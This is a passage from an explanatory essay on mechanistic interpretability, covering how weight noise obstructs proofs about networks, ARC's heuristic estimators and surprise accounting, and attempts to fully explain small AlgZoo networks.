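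## Why does unstructured noise in the weights stand in the way of a complete explanation?

After researchers have described every pattern they can find in a network's weights, the real weights still differ from the description by small amounts. Structureless noise refers to these differences, whether they are parts of the weights or errors of an approximation, as long as nobody has found a pattern in them. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the work on compact proofs, Gross calls this noise the remaining bottleneck.

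### Where the noise comes from

Training starts from random weights and changes them only to lower the loss. In the flat directions described earlier, the loss barely moves the weights from their starting values, so some of the initial randomness survives unless training also penalizes large weights. Training also uses small random batches of data and stops after a limited number of steps, which leaves the weights slightly off the values they would have settled at.

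Superposition adds interference because a network with more features than dimensions can't make all the features perpendicular, so a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. Two random directions in the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2 small typically overlap by 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. If 64 other features are active at strength 1, the reading is typically off by 0.036 × √64 ≈ 0.29.

Noise of this kind has no short description because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible noise patterns. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than 10 bits shorter than an n-bit string, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by that much. Suppose each of the 8,320 weights in the largest-number network contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Recording that noise to the nearest 0.0001 takes about 8.7 bits per weight, or 72,000 bits in total, compared with 200 bits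 for the sentence that describes the network's task. Every further decimal place adds another 28,000 bits.

The exception is a description that reruns training from the original random seed, which reproduces all the noise but doesn't show whether the noise matters.

### Why harmless noise is hard to prove harmless

We have to write out the noise in full if we want to explain the exact weights, but we can leave it out when explaining the network's performance, provided we can show that the noise doesn't harm that performance.

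Suppose the right answer's score leads a wrong answer's by 1, and 1,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01, are then added to the wrong answer's score. If every error is positive, they sum to 10 and the network fails. If the signs are independent and random, the sum is typically about 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32 in size, and it exceeds 1 only about once in 1,300 cases. With random signs the network therefore nearly always works, but a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a sum of 10.

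The typical sum of 0.32 depends on the errors being unrelated. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.01, which is hard to notice in any one pair, the typical sum would rise to about 1.05, enough to change many answers. A proof therefore has to rule out faint patterns that would make the errors add up, even if the errors look random.

The gap grows when errors pass through several layers. Suppose a large square matrix of independent random numbers is scaled so that it leaves the length of a typical vector unchanged. It still stretches the worst-case vector to about twice its length. Ten such matrices in a row also roughly preserve a typical vector's length, but multiplying their worst cases gives a bound of about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the original length. This bound assumes that each matrix's output is the worst possible input for the next, which is very unlikely unless something has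 aligned the matrices.

### Four small matrices

Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in the attention of the largest-number network. The 64 × 64 matrix of attention scores is a product of four smaller matrices. To avoid multiplying them in full, they removed the one or two strongest rank-one patterns from each. The products that involve these patterns take little compute to calculate exactly, which leaves one error term, the product of the four remnants.

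The proof depends on how much this error term can favour one number over another, which is the largest difference between two entries in the same row. In the network studied most closely, the true value is 1.85. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7 on the same scale, so the error is about a quarter of that increase and can't give a smaller number a higher score than a larger one.

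The table shows their bounds on that difference. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Method | Bound | Equivalent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remnants and read off the difference | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two matrices and bound the product of the two | 7.9 | 1.1 |
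| Multiply all four and use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Combine row differences and entry sizes, one remnant at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 97, the proof can't rule out that a number 13 below the largest gets more attention than the largest. With a bound of 2,732, it allows for an error about six times as large as the whole range of attention scores across the numbers 0 to 63. The Frobenius norm overestimates the largest singular value of each remnant by a factor of only about 2.8 on average, but four such factors multiply to 64, the ratio of 2,732 to 43. Gross and colleagues considered the Frobenius norm because it is the best bound they know on the largest singular value that always holds and takes less time to verify than finding all the singular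 values.

The looser bounds also weaken the guarantee on accuracy. When the researchers stopped multiplying any of the remnants and used the bound of 97, leaving the rest of the proof unchanged, the guaranteed accuracy of this network fell from 64 to 29 percent. They say that bounding the factor matrices separately leads to a trivial guarantee. They must mean bounds cruder than 97, since 29 percent is far above the roughly 1.6 percent that guessing would achieve.

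In this network, multiplying the four matrices gives the error, which is 1.85. This takes little compute because the matrices are small and have no nonlinearity between them. In a deep network, nonlinear layers separate the matrices, so the combined effect of the errors depends on the input.

### Proving that there is no structure

ARC concludes from this case that, more generally, a proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, including interactions that are incidental to the behaviour in question. In an image classifier, for example, researchers may find that a neuron detecting curves feeds a later curve detector through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. To guarantee that the later neuron responds to a curve, they would also have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. In practice, researchers assume that none does unless somebody points one out.

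Mathematicians have similar trouble with the digits of π. About a tenth of the known digits are zeros, as we would expect if the digits were random, but nobody has proved that this proportion holds in the long run. The digits aren't random, since a short program can print them, so a proof would have to show that the rule generating them produces each digit equally often in the long run. ARC gives other examples, including the behaviour of some cryptographic hash functions, and concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

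The comparison with π is imperfect because a network with finitely many possible inputs always has a brute-force proof, whereas π has infinitely many digits and no amount of checking can settle the question. A network may still lack a proof short enough to write down. The 29 percent guarantee also came from the best method the researchers found, and a cleverer method might give a tighter bound with the same amount of computation. ARC's pessimism is therefore a judgement based on experience with similar problems, and it has not been proved.

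### Leaving the noise out

A lossy description, such as a rounded copy of the weights, drops the noise and keeps only what the network needs. But to transfer a guarantee from the simplified network to the original, we still have to bound the effect of the noise we dropped.

One option is to use the simplified network instead of the original. In the largest-number network, removing the effect of position on attention doesn't reduce accuracy. Simplification does more harm to language models. The decomposed 67-million-parameter model described earlier lost most of the benefit of the later part of its training when it ran only on the weights marked as important, so the discarded part wasn't all noise.

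Another option is to average over the noise by replacing the real values with random ones of the same size. Gross and colleagues did this for the four remnants, whose entries look close to normally distributed. Over 100 random draws, the largest difference was 1.31 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. That average is 29 percent below the true value of 1.85, but much closer to it than any of the bounds. This estimate is not a guarantee, because training did not draw the weights at random.

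Researchers can also try to train the noise away. Forcing most weights to be exactly zero removes small remnants from those weights, and penalties can reduce the interaction between features, as in the attempted proof for the story-writing model. Interference is harder to remove, because it comes with the ability to handle more features than the network has dimensions. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct deep networks with d neurons per layer that carry out logical circuits with about d^1.5 signals per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 neurons, that would be about 32,000 signals instead of 1,000. A network trained to avoid interference altogether would have to give up the extra signals or become much wider.

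### Noise that turns out to do something

The value of 1.85 is also evidence that the remnants are not pure noise. It is about four standard deviations above the average of the random draws, and the errors are larger where both numbers are large. Gross and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training data. When the largest number is high, the second-largest tends to be further below it, so errors in attention do less damage and training does less to correct them. If they are right, the pattern shows where errors do less damage, but the errors serve no purpose.

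The singular values also suggest that the remnants are mostly noise. For a matrix of independent random entries, a standard formula predicts the largest singular value from the matrix's dimensions and Frobenius norm. Averaged over the 151 networks, the largest singular value of the two square remnants is about 1.5, close to the prediction. For the other two remnants, which come from the representations of the 64 numbers, it is about 3.8, compared with a prediction of 3.0, so the researchers could probably have extracted a little more structure from them.

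In the networks for modular addition, Yip and colleagues found that an apparent error, the neurons' weak response at twice their main frequency, has a function. A good approximate explanation can therefore leave a working part of the mechanism in its error term, though we can't infer from this one case how much of the noise in other networks has a function.

Weights can even be useful while remaining random. Hänni and colleagues consider a single layer of ReLU neurons with random weights, whose inputs are each 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1 at a time. They prove that a later layer can almost certainly read off, for any two inputs, whether both are 1. The later layer adds the outputs of the neurons where the two inputs' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. If only one of the two inputs is 1, the other's weight has no effect, so the added and subtracted outputs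 cancel on average. If both are 1, their contributions reinforce each other in the added neurons and partly cancel in the subtracted ones, so the total is positive. Halving the remaining error takes about four times as many neurons in the random layer.

The first layer has no discernible pattern, yet deleting it would destroy the computation. There is a short explanation for why nearly all such networks work, which is that the weights are random and the next layer reads them by a simple rule. To show that a particular network works, we would still have to check that its weights are not among the rare draws that fail. Gross and colleagues cite these results when they speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors fail to compound in a given network. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) relies on similar reasoning, since its bounds on the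 leakage between signals also hold only with high probability.

### Do networks correct their own errors?

A proof would be much easier if the network removed errors as it went along. Suppose a signal should be 0 or 1 but arrives with a small error. Two ReLU neurons can calculate

2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75),

which is exactly 0 for any x up to 0.25 and exactly 1 for any x from 0.75 upwards. If each layer doubles the error, an initial error of 0.01 grows to 0.32 after five layers, too much for this correction. If the network corrects the signal after every layer, the error never gets beyond 0.02, however many layers there are. The proof then has to show only that the error entering each correction is below 0.25, and it needs no assumption about how errors from distant layers combine.

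This simple version takes two neurons per signal, so it doesn't work when there are more signals than neurons. Hänni and colleagues designed correction layers for that case, which is how their networks can be deep without errors building up. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) restates the condition under which these layers work. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of active signals, a correction layer with d neurons and F signals tolerates an incoming error of about d^¼/F^½. The computation before it produces an error of about 1/√d. The error is small enough if

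1/√d ≤ d^¼/F^½, which means F ≤ d^1.5.

This sets the limit of 32,000 signals for 1,000 neurons. At that limit, both the error and the tolerance are about 0.03. The theory covers signals that are exactly 0 or 1 and describes what happens as networks become very large, so these figures shouldn't be taken as predictions for a real network.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for signs of such correction in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They turned the activations at an early layer slightly towards a chosen direction and measured the change near the end of the network. As earlier researchers had found, small turns have almost no effect there, so these models suppress small errors that enter at an early layer.

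Their new test asks whether the models treat features differently from other directions. An error-correcting network should respond to a change along one feature but suppress an equally large change spread over several, because interference looks like the latter. The researchers estimated directions for properties such as wealth and gender from pairs of contrasting sentences. They then compared each direction with mixtures of two, using the formula

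response = F(Σ wᵢ|vᵢ|ᵖ),

where vᵢ is the size of the change along feature i, wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to that feature, and F is some function. If p is 2, a mixture has as much effect as a single feature, once we adjust for the two sensitivities. If p is larger, the mixture has less effect.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for these directions and 2.19 for the most active SAE features, compared with about 2.0 for random directions. The result for the contrasting sentences held in all six models, but the difference is small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs to be only about 5 percent larger than a single feature to have the same effect. In a small denoising network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true features but only 2.3 to 2.6 for moderately wrong directions, so the true p in language models may be higher than measured.

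Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the models may instead have learned a general robustness unrelated to interference, or may pull unusual activations back towards the usual range without treating features as fixed directions. In preliminary work, they also found directions with a high p that don't otherwise behave like features, so p alone can't identify features.

Each of these measurements is a median over 30 short pieces of text, so even if language models do correct errors, the measurements describe only typical behaviour. Worst cases also occur in real networks. In the decomposed 67-million-parameter model, a deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unimportant weights whose removal ruined the predictions. To use error correction in a proof, researchers would have to find the mechanism in the weights and show how large an error it tolerates on every input.

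## How can an explanation be scored when nothing can be proved?

A proof about a network has to rule out every faint pattern that could make small errors add up. Mathematicians who can't rule out such patterns often estimate anyway, assuming there are none until somebody points one out. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu, then all at ARC, asked whether this kind of reasoning could be made as exact as proof.

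### Assuming that quantities are unrelated

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If the primality of x tells us nothing about the primality of x + 2, both are prime for about one x in 85. The same reasoning predicts about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. It rests on the presumption of independence, which says that without any information about how X and Y are related, we should estimate the average of their product as

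E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

We revise the estimate when we notice a relation between the numbers. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30 percent. The revision can be much larger. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1, although presuming independence predicts as many such pairs as pairs that differ by 2.

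Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 percent of them. They warn against taking the figure seriously, because without a formal standard nobody can check how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

### Means and covariances in a small network

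The same presumption can estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. Christiano and colleagues describe the method for circuits that add and multiply, but it also works for ReLU neurons. Suppose that an input z follows a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Two neurons compute ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and a third computes

ReLU(ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) − 1).

We can estimate the third neuron's average output in steps:

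1. Each of the first two neurons has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The input to the third neuron therefore has mean 0.399 + 0.399 − 1 = −0.202. If we track only means, the estimated output is ReLU(−0.202) = 0.
2. The input also varies. If we presume that the first two neurons are independent, their variances add up to 0.682. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average after ReLU is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. This gives 0.238.
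3. The two neurons are not independent, because they are never active together. Their covariance is −0.159, which lowers the variance of the input to 0.682 − 2 × 0.159 ≈ 0.363. The estimate becomes 0.153.

The true average is 0.167. The remaining error arises because the third neuron's input doesn't follow a bell curve. Christiano and colleagues use the bell curve as a default because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with the given means and covariances, and so adds the least structure beyond them.

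A network with n neurons has about n²/2 covariances, which is too many to track if n is large. In the version of the method that uses less computation, an argument is a list of the pairs of neurons whose covariance matters, and the calculation sets all other covariances to zero. An explanation of the network is then a list of relations between its neurons, and adding to the list changes the estimate.

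### What an estimator should satisfy

Christiano and colleagues call a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess a heuristic estimator. They list six properties that a good one should have:

- It estimates a constant correctly.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- A proof that a quantity is at least zero can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate at or above zero.
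- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
- It presumes independence when no argument gives a reason not to.

They knew of no estimator with all six. The covariance method and its extension to higher-order correlations fail the one on proofs, because they can give estimates that are provably impossible. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the covariance is 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, the method sets it to zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A sensible repair here is to guess 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance, which raises the estimate to 0.42. For higher-order correlations, they knew of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

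Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, looked for a further property, that nobody should be able to predict an estimator's errors from its own outputs. Consider the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit counts as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits bring it to the true sum, 78. Before seeing any proof, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90, because otherwise it should already have changed its mind. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a smaller set contained in Π, the condition is

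G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A program could satisfy this condition by recognising expressions of this form and treating them as a special case, and the condition doesn't determine the estimate for any simple quantity. The researchers therefore tried requiring that errors average to zero over a class of problems and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. They proved that computing a linear estimator of this kind for products of correlated bell-curve variables is #P-hard, which makes a fast method very unlikely.

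They also tried the permanent of a matrix. To calculate it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products over all possible choices. Three easy estimates use the row sums, the column sums and the sum of all entries. The combination that meets the accuracy requirement can give a negative answer for a matrix without negative entries, such as a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros. A more natural combination, the row estimate times the column estimate divided by the whole-matrix estimate, is never negative for matrices without negative entries, but it doesn't meet the accuracy requirement. The researchers concluded that this approach is unlikely to succeed. There is therefore still no general definition of a good estimator, though particular estimates can be useful without one.

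### An estimate for the largest-number network

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), Gabriel Wu estimated the accuracy of the largest-number network. His calculation roughly follows the cubic proof from Gross and colleagues, but where the proof uses the worst case for an error term, Wu approximates the term. ARC reports that his estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds are. Even the cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of only 95.3 percent, while the true figure is 99.92 percent.

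The two kinds of number measure slightly different things. Wu estimates soft accuracy, the average probability the network gives to the right answer, so a right answer with probability 0.6 counts as 0.6. He also considers only inputs with four different numbers, which are 91 percent of all inputs. More importantly, an estimate may be too high, unlike a valid lower bound. We know that the estimates are good only because the network is small enough to test on every input.

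Testing a few hundred random inputs would also give a good estimate, but Wu deduces his from the weights, which makes it mechanistic. Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons in 2022 for wanting a mechanistic estimate. Sampling would work equally well if someone had scrambled the network's code beyond recognition, so it can't show why the network is accurate. It also can't measure very rare events, since telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples. A later section compares mechanistic estimates with sampling on the small networks of ARC's *AlgZoo*.

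Wu found it confusing to separate the estimator from the argument in this setting and treated them as one object. This is a problem for scoring because an explanation's length depends on which parts of the calculation count as explanation.

### Counting surprise in bits

An accurate estimate can still be a poor explanation. Checking every input proves that a circuit always outputs TRUE, but each check succeeds for no apparent reason, so the proof leaves as many coincidences as there were before. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues suggested scoring an argument by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the fact being explained, minus the argument's length. They considered this too crude because not every step of an argument is a coincidence.

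ARC's surprise accounting refines the idea:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences noted in the explanation, and the second measures how improbable the fact still is once we accept the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. A tree of seven AND and OR gates combines them into one value, and a second tree of the same shape combines the same inputs into another. Some of the connections pass through a NOT gate. A final OR gate joins the two trees, and the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

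| Pattern noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The final OR, the NOT gates, and the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE, which makes 256 bits.

An OR gate with two random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Stating that the final gate is an OR and not an AND adds 1 bit to the explanation and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits.

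The NOT gates follow a pattern. Where an input enters the first layer of gates, exactly one of the two trees has a NOT gate. At every later connection, either both trees have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs of corresponding connections, so the pattern adds 15 bits. It makes corresponding values in the two trees tend to disagree. The values entering the first layer always disagree, so their correlation is −1. If two corresponding gates there are of different types, their outputs also always disagree, but if both are ANDs or both are ORs, their outputs disagree only half the time. As long as the gate types look random, the correlation therefore halves at each layer, reaching −1/8 at the final gate. Both inputs to that gate are then FALSE with probability (1 − 1/8)/4 ≈ 0.219, so it outputs TRUE with probability 0.781. Adding the 15 bits saves only 15.08 bits elsewhere, so the total hardly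 changes.

The last pattern is that wherever one tree has an AND gate, the other has an OR. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. Since corresponding gates always differ, the disagreement persists through every layer, and the two trees always give opposite outputs. One of those outputs must be TRUE, so the final OR gate is always TRUE and nothing is left to explain. This explanation is also a proof, but a heuristic explanation need not be one. For a cryptographic hash function, ARC expects that we can't do better than treat the outputs as random.

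### When to stop looking

ARC proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the fact. ARC built the circuit by choosing the first tree at random, negating a copy of it, and joining the two with an OR gate. This fixed seven gates and 14 possible NOT gates in the copy, the type of the final gate, and whether the last two connections match. Those 23 binary choices equal the 23 bits of the best explanation, so there is no reason to expect a better one. An explanation of 107 bits would have left good reason to keep looking.

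The formula closely resembles the two-part code, with the explanation as the hypothesis and the observed behaviour as the data. ARC also compares it to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models. In bits, for a model with k parameters and n data points, that criterion is

(k/2) · log₂ n − log₂ P(data | model),

up to a constant factor. The first term penalises free parameters, much as surprise accounting penalises coincidences.

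The resemblance has limits, because somebody who has the circuit can calculate every output, so none of the 256 bits would have to be transmitted. They measure the uncertainty of a person who has not yet done the calculation. The surprise of an explanation also differs from the length of a sentence that states it. "The bottom half negates the top half" has 36 characters and takes 288 bits at 8 bits each, which is more than the 256 bits with no explanation. Surprise accounting assigns it 23 bits because that is how improbable the arrangement would be if all the choices were random.

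### Who sets the price of a coincidence?

Those 23 bits depend on judgements about what could have been different. Noticing the final OR gate takes one bit because ARC treats AND and OR as equally likely. ARC counts no bits for noticing that the eight inputs enter both trees in the same order. The second tree could have received them in 315 arrangements, ignoring swaps between the two inputs of a gate, so including this information would add 8.3 bits. The best explanation would still be far ahead, but its total would no longer match the 23 choices unless we also counted the order of the inputs as a choice.

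A different starting point changes the ranking. The figure of 256 bits treats the outputs as independent coin tosses. If we instead keep the two trees and their shared inputs but choose every gate and every NOT at random, about 1 in 20 of the resulting circuits will output TRUE for every input. Someone who knows only this would assign the fact a surprise of 4.3 bits, less than the 23 bits of the full explanation, without knowing why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting therefore has to use the same starting point for all explanations of a fact, and ARC's example doesn't provide a general rule for choosing it.

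The same trick works with covariances. For a network with 1,000 neurons, an argument may have to list many of the 499,500 pairs. An estimator that tracks every covariance by default needs no list, so the explanation seems to add no length, although the calculation takes longer. Counting computation as well as bits would reveal this extra work, but it would reintroduce the two separate measures, length and accuracy, that ARC wanted to combine.

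The stopping rule is even harder to apply to a trained network, because nobody chose its weights one by one. The largest-number network stores its weights in 266,240 bits, which is an upper limit on how much training could have selected. The actual amount must be lower, since some of the initial randomness survives training. The volume of good weights, described earlier, is a natural measure of it, but estimates of that volume are unreliable in absolute terms. The amount of optimization also depends on the network's history. For example, drawing random circuits until one always outputs TRUE involves about 4.3 bits of selection, while ARC's construction involves 23, even though both could produce the same circuit.

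ARC plans to automate the search for explanations, so that nobody has to calculate the surprise of every observation by hand. A program would start with a general form of explanation that has adjustable parameters, and adjust them by gradient descent to lower the total surprise. ARC expects that this would have to happen alongside the network's training, so that the explanation can account for how training shaped the weights, including any planted backdoor. If a lookup table has the lowest total, ARC accepts the table as the explanation. The section on stored facts examines this position.

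### When the explanation misses something

Heuristic reasoning can lead to high confidence in a wrong answer. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. But if we presume that being a cube and being a sum of two cubes are unrelated, we should expect infinitely many solutions, thinly spread, with about three among values up to a million. A search of that range finds none, which has a probability of about 5 percent under the presumption. The presumption ignores a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. All large solutions would have to come from smaller ones in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none. Taking this into account changes the estimated probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0.

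Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The presumption of independence instead predicts infinitely many, though they are rare, and a counterexample to Euler's conjecture appeared in 1988.

Networks can contain structure that is just as easy to miss. Suppose one layer computes a complicated, random-looking bit h(x) and passes it on together with x. The next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two bits agree. The output is always 1, but an estimator that treats the two computations of h(x) as independent coin tosses gives this output a probability of only one half. Surprise accounting gives a warning, because every observed 1 adds one bit of surprise.

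Arguments can also mislead when someone selects them. For example, the sum of 10,000 unpredictable values, each +1 or −1, typically lies within about 100 of zero, but a person who reveals only the positive values, each with a valid proof, can push the estimate to about 5,000. Letting two opponents take turns doesn't always help, because one side's arguments may be individually stronger. Christiano and colleagues reply that an estimate is still a reasonable belief when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead, and that the worst failures seem confined to badly behaved quantities. They acknowledge that if the problem turned out to be general, it would call the whole project into question.

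Surprise accounting provides some protection against selected arguments, since if an argument leads us to expect a sum of 5,000, a true sum near zero will be extremely surprising. But this requires knowing the true sum. For a network, we usually don't know whether the fact we most want to establish is true, such as that the network never does a certain harmful thing.

One way around this is to start from a fact that sampling can support and look for its best explanation. Suppose tests had shown only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99 percent of its inputs. That allows up to two exceptions, so without an explanation the fact has a surprise of about 241 bits. The 23-bit explanation still has the lowest total of the four in the table, and it implies that there are no exceptions. A low-surprise explanation of common behaviour can therefore lead to a conclusion about untested inputs.

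The step is less safe for a network that fails rarely. If the network fails on one input in a million, a test on 1,000 random inputs will almost certainly miss the failure, and an explanation that omits the cause of the failure will score better than one that includes it. It might help to explain the network's average loss first and then adjust the explanation with an objective that concentrates on rare events. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make such conclusions robust, but its only proposed test of thoroughness is the comparison with optimization, which nobody yet knows how to calculate for a trained network.

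## How large a trained network has been explained in full?

ARC counts an explanation of a network as complete when the explanation's total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimization that selected the network, both measured in bits. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for complete explanations. The networks do simple tasks on random inputs, so their accuracy doesn't depend on facts about the outside world.

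ARC has worked longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 7, 2, 9, the right answer is position 1. These networks are recurrent, which means that they read one number x at a time and update a list h of neuron values, which start at zero:

h ← ReLU(A·h + b·x).

After the network reads the last number, a third set of weights, C, converts h into a score for each position, and the network picks the position with the highest score. ARC has described its work on three of these networks, and it learned enough from each to build a more accurate one by hand.

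| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built network | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.992% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) | Partly |

### Ten parameters in 40 bits

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. After reading u and then v, the first neuron of the hand-built network holds ReLU(v − u) and the second holds ReLU(u − v). The score for position 1 is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for position 2 is the second minus the first. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks position 1.

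The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. Its second score minus its first is p·u − q·v, where p and q are positive and their values depend on which of six wedges of the input plane contains the input. In four wedges, knowing which of p and q is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The other two contain the line u = v, where the right answer changes, so p and q have to be almost equal there. They differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which tilts the network's boundary about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the line. The network errs on inputs between the boundary and the line, on both sides of the origin. These two gaps cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π, which predicts one error in about 12,900 inputs, and the measured rate is roughly one in 13,000.

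ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

- The signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of the four entries of A is larger than 1 in size, take 14 bits.
- Which of p and q is larger in each of the four easy wedges takes 4 bits.
- The near-equality of p and q in the other two wedges takes 22 bits, because a match to 1 part in 2¹¹ is an 11-bit coincidence.

The calculation is almost exact, so it leaves hardly any surprise. The total is about 40 bits, compared with 320 bits for the ten weights at 32 bits each. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization that went into the network, since training probably had to make p and q nearly equal. But nobody has measured that optimization, and the match isn't exact. For example, swapping the two neurons would give an equally good network, so training needed to supply at most 13 of the first 14 bits.

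ARC found this explanation by checking the wedges almost one by one. The number of such regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so for a sequence of ten numbers the same method would use far more bits than the weights contain.

### Sixteen neurons

For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to cover several regions with one check. This gave two estimates of the network's accuracy, one needing more computation than the other. Both were roughly as efficient as random sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network.

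The 432-parameter network has too many regions even for that, so ARC looked for the meaning of individual neurons. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. If they hold m and s, their updates are approximately

m ← ReLU(m + s) and s ← ReLU(x − m − s).

For the sequence 3, 5, 4, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0). The sum m + s is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 7 holds this maximum minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar differences, but neuron 6 leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. These neurons are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

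The hand-built network uses 22 neurons to calculate all ten maxima that leave out one number. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it must use a different method for at least part of the calculation. Most of the 11 neurons that haven't been decoded have many strong connections, and ARC hasn't matched them to neurons in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five decoded neurons are approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated ones. Most importantly, ARC has not been able to estimate the network's accuracy adequately from these descriptions.

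Several readers have tried to complete the explanation. One closely approximated neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 using the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that replacing every number except the two largest with zero raises the network's accuracy to 100 percent, so the other eight numbers seem to cause the errors. Removing almost any neuron severely reduced the network's performance, which suggests that no small part of the network is responsible for most of it. These findings came largely from running the network on chosen inputs, and neither reader derived the network's accuracy from its weights.

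A reader later made a stronger claim in the discussion of Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), reporting an exact calculation of the network's accuracy from its weights. The result, 0.953019, was identical to a figure from sampling. Sampling a million sequences leaves a typical error of about 0.0002, so agreement to six decimal places would require an enormous sample or using the same inputs for both figures. The code is private, so other researchers can't check which it was. In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone for ARC.

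Researchers have analysed larger networks, such as the 8,320-weight one that picks the largest of four numbers, but by less demanding standards.

### Competing with random samples

ARC now focuses on the weaker goal of estimating a network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Running the 432-parameter network once takes about 6,000 operations, so running it on a thousand random sequences takes about 6 million and gives the accuracy with a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate should come as close with the same number of operations. Since one estimate could be close by luck, ARC proposes averaging the squared error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights or by training from different random seeds. ARC thinks matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough,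 though still easier than a full explanation.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) generalises this goal into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a context that specifies which question we are asking. According to the conjecture, every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, that satisfy three conditions for every tolerance ε:

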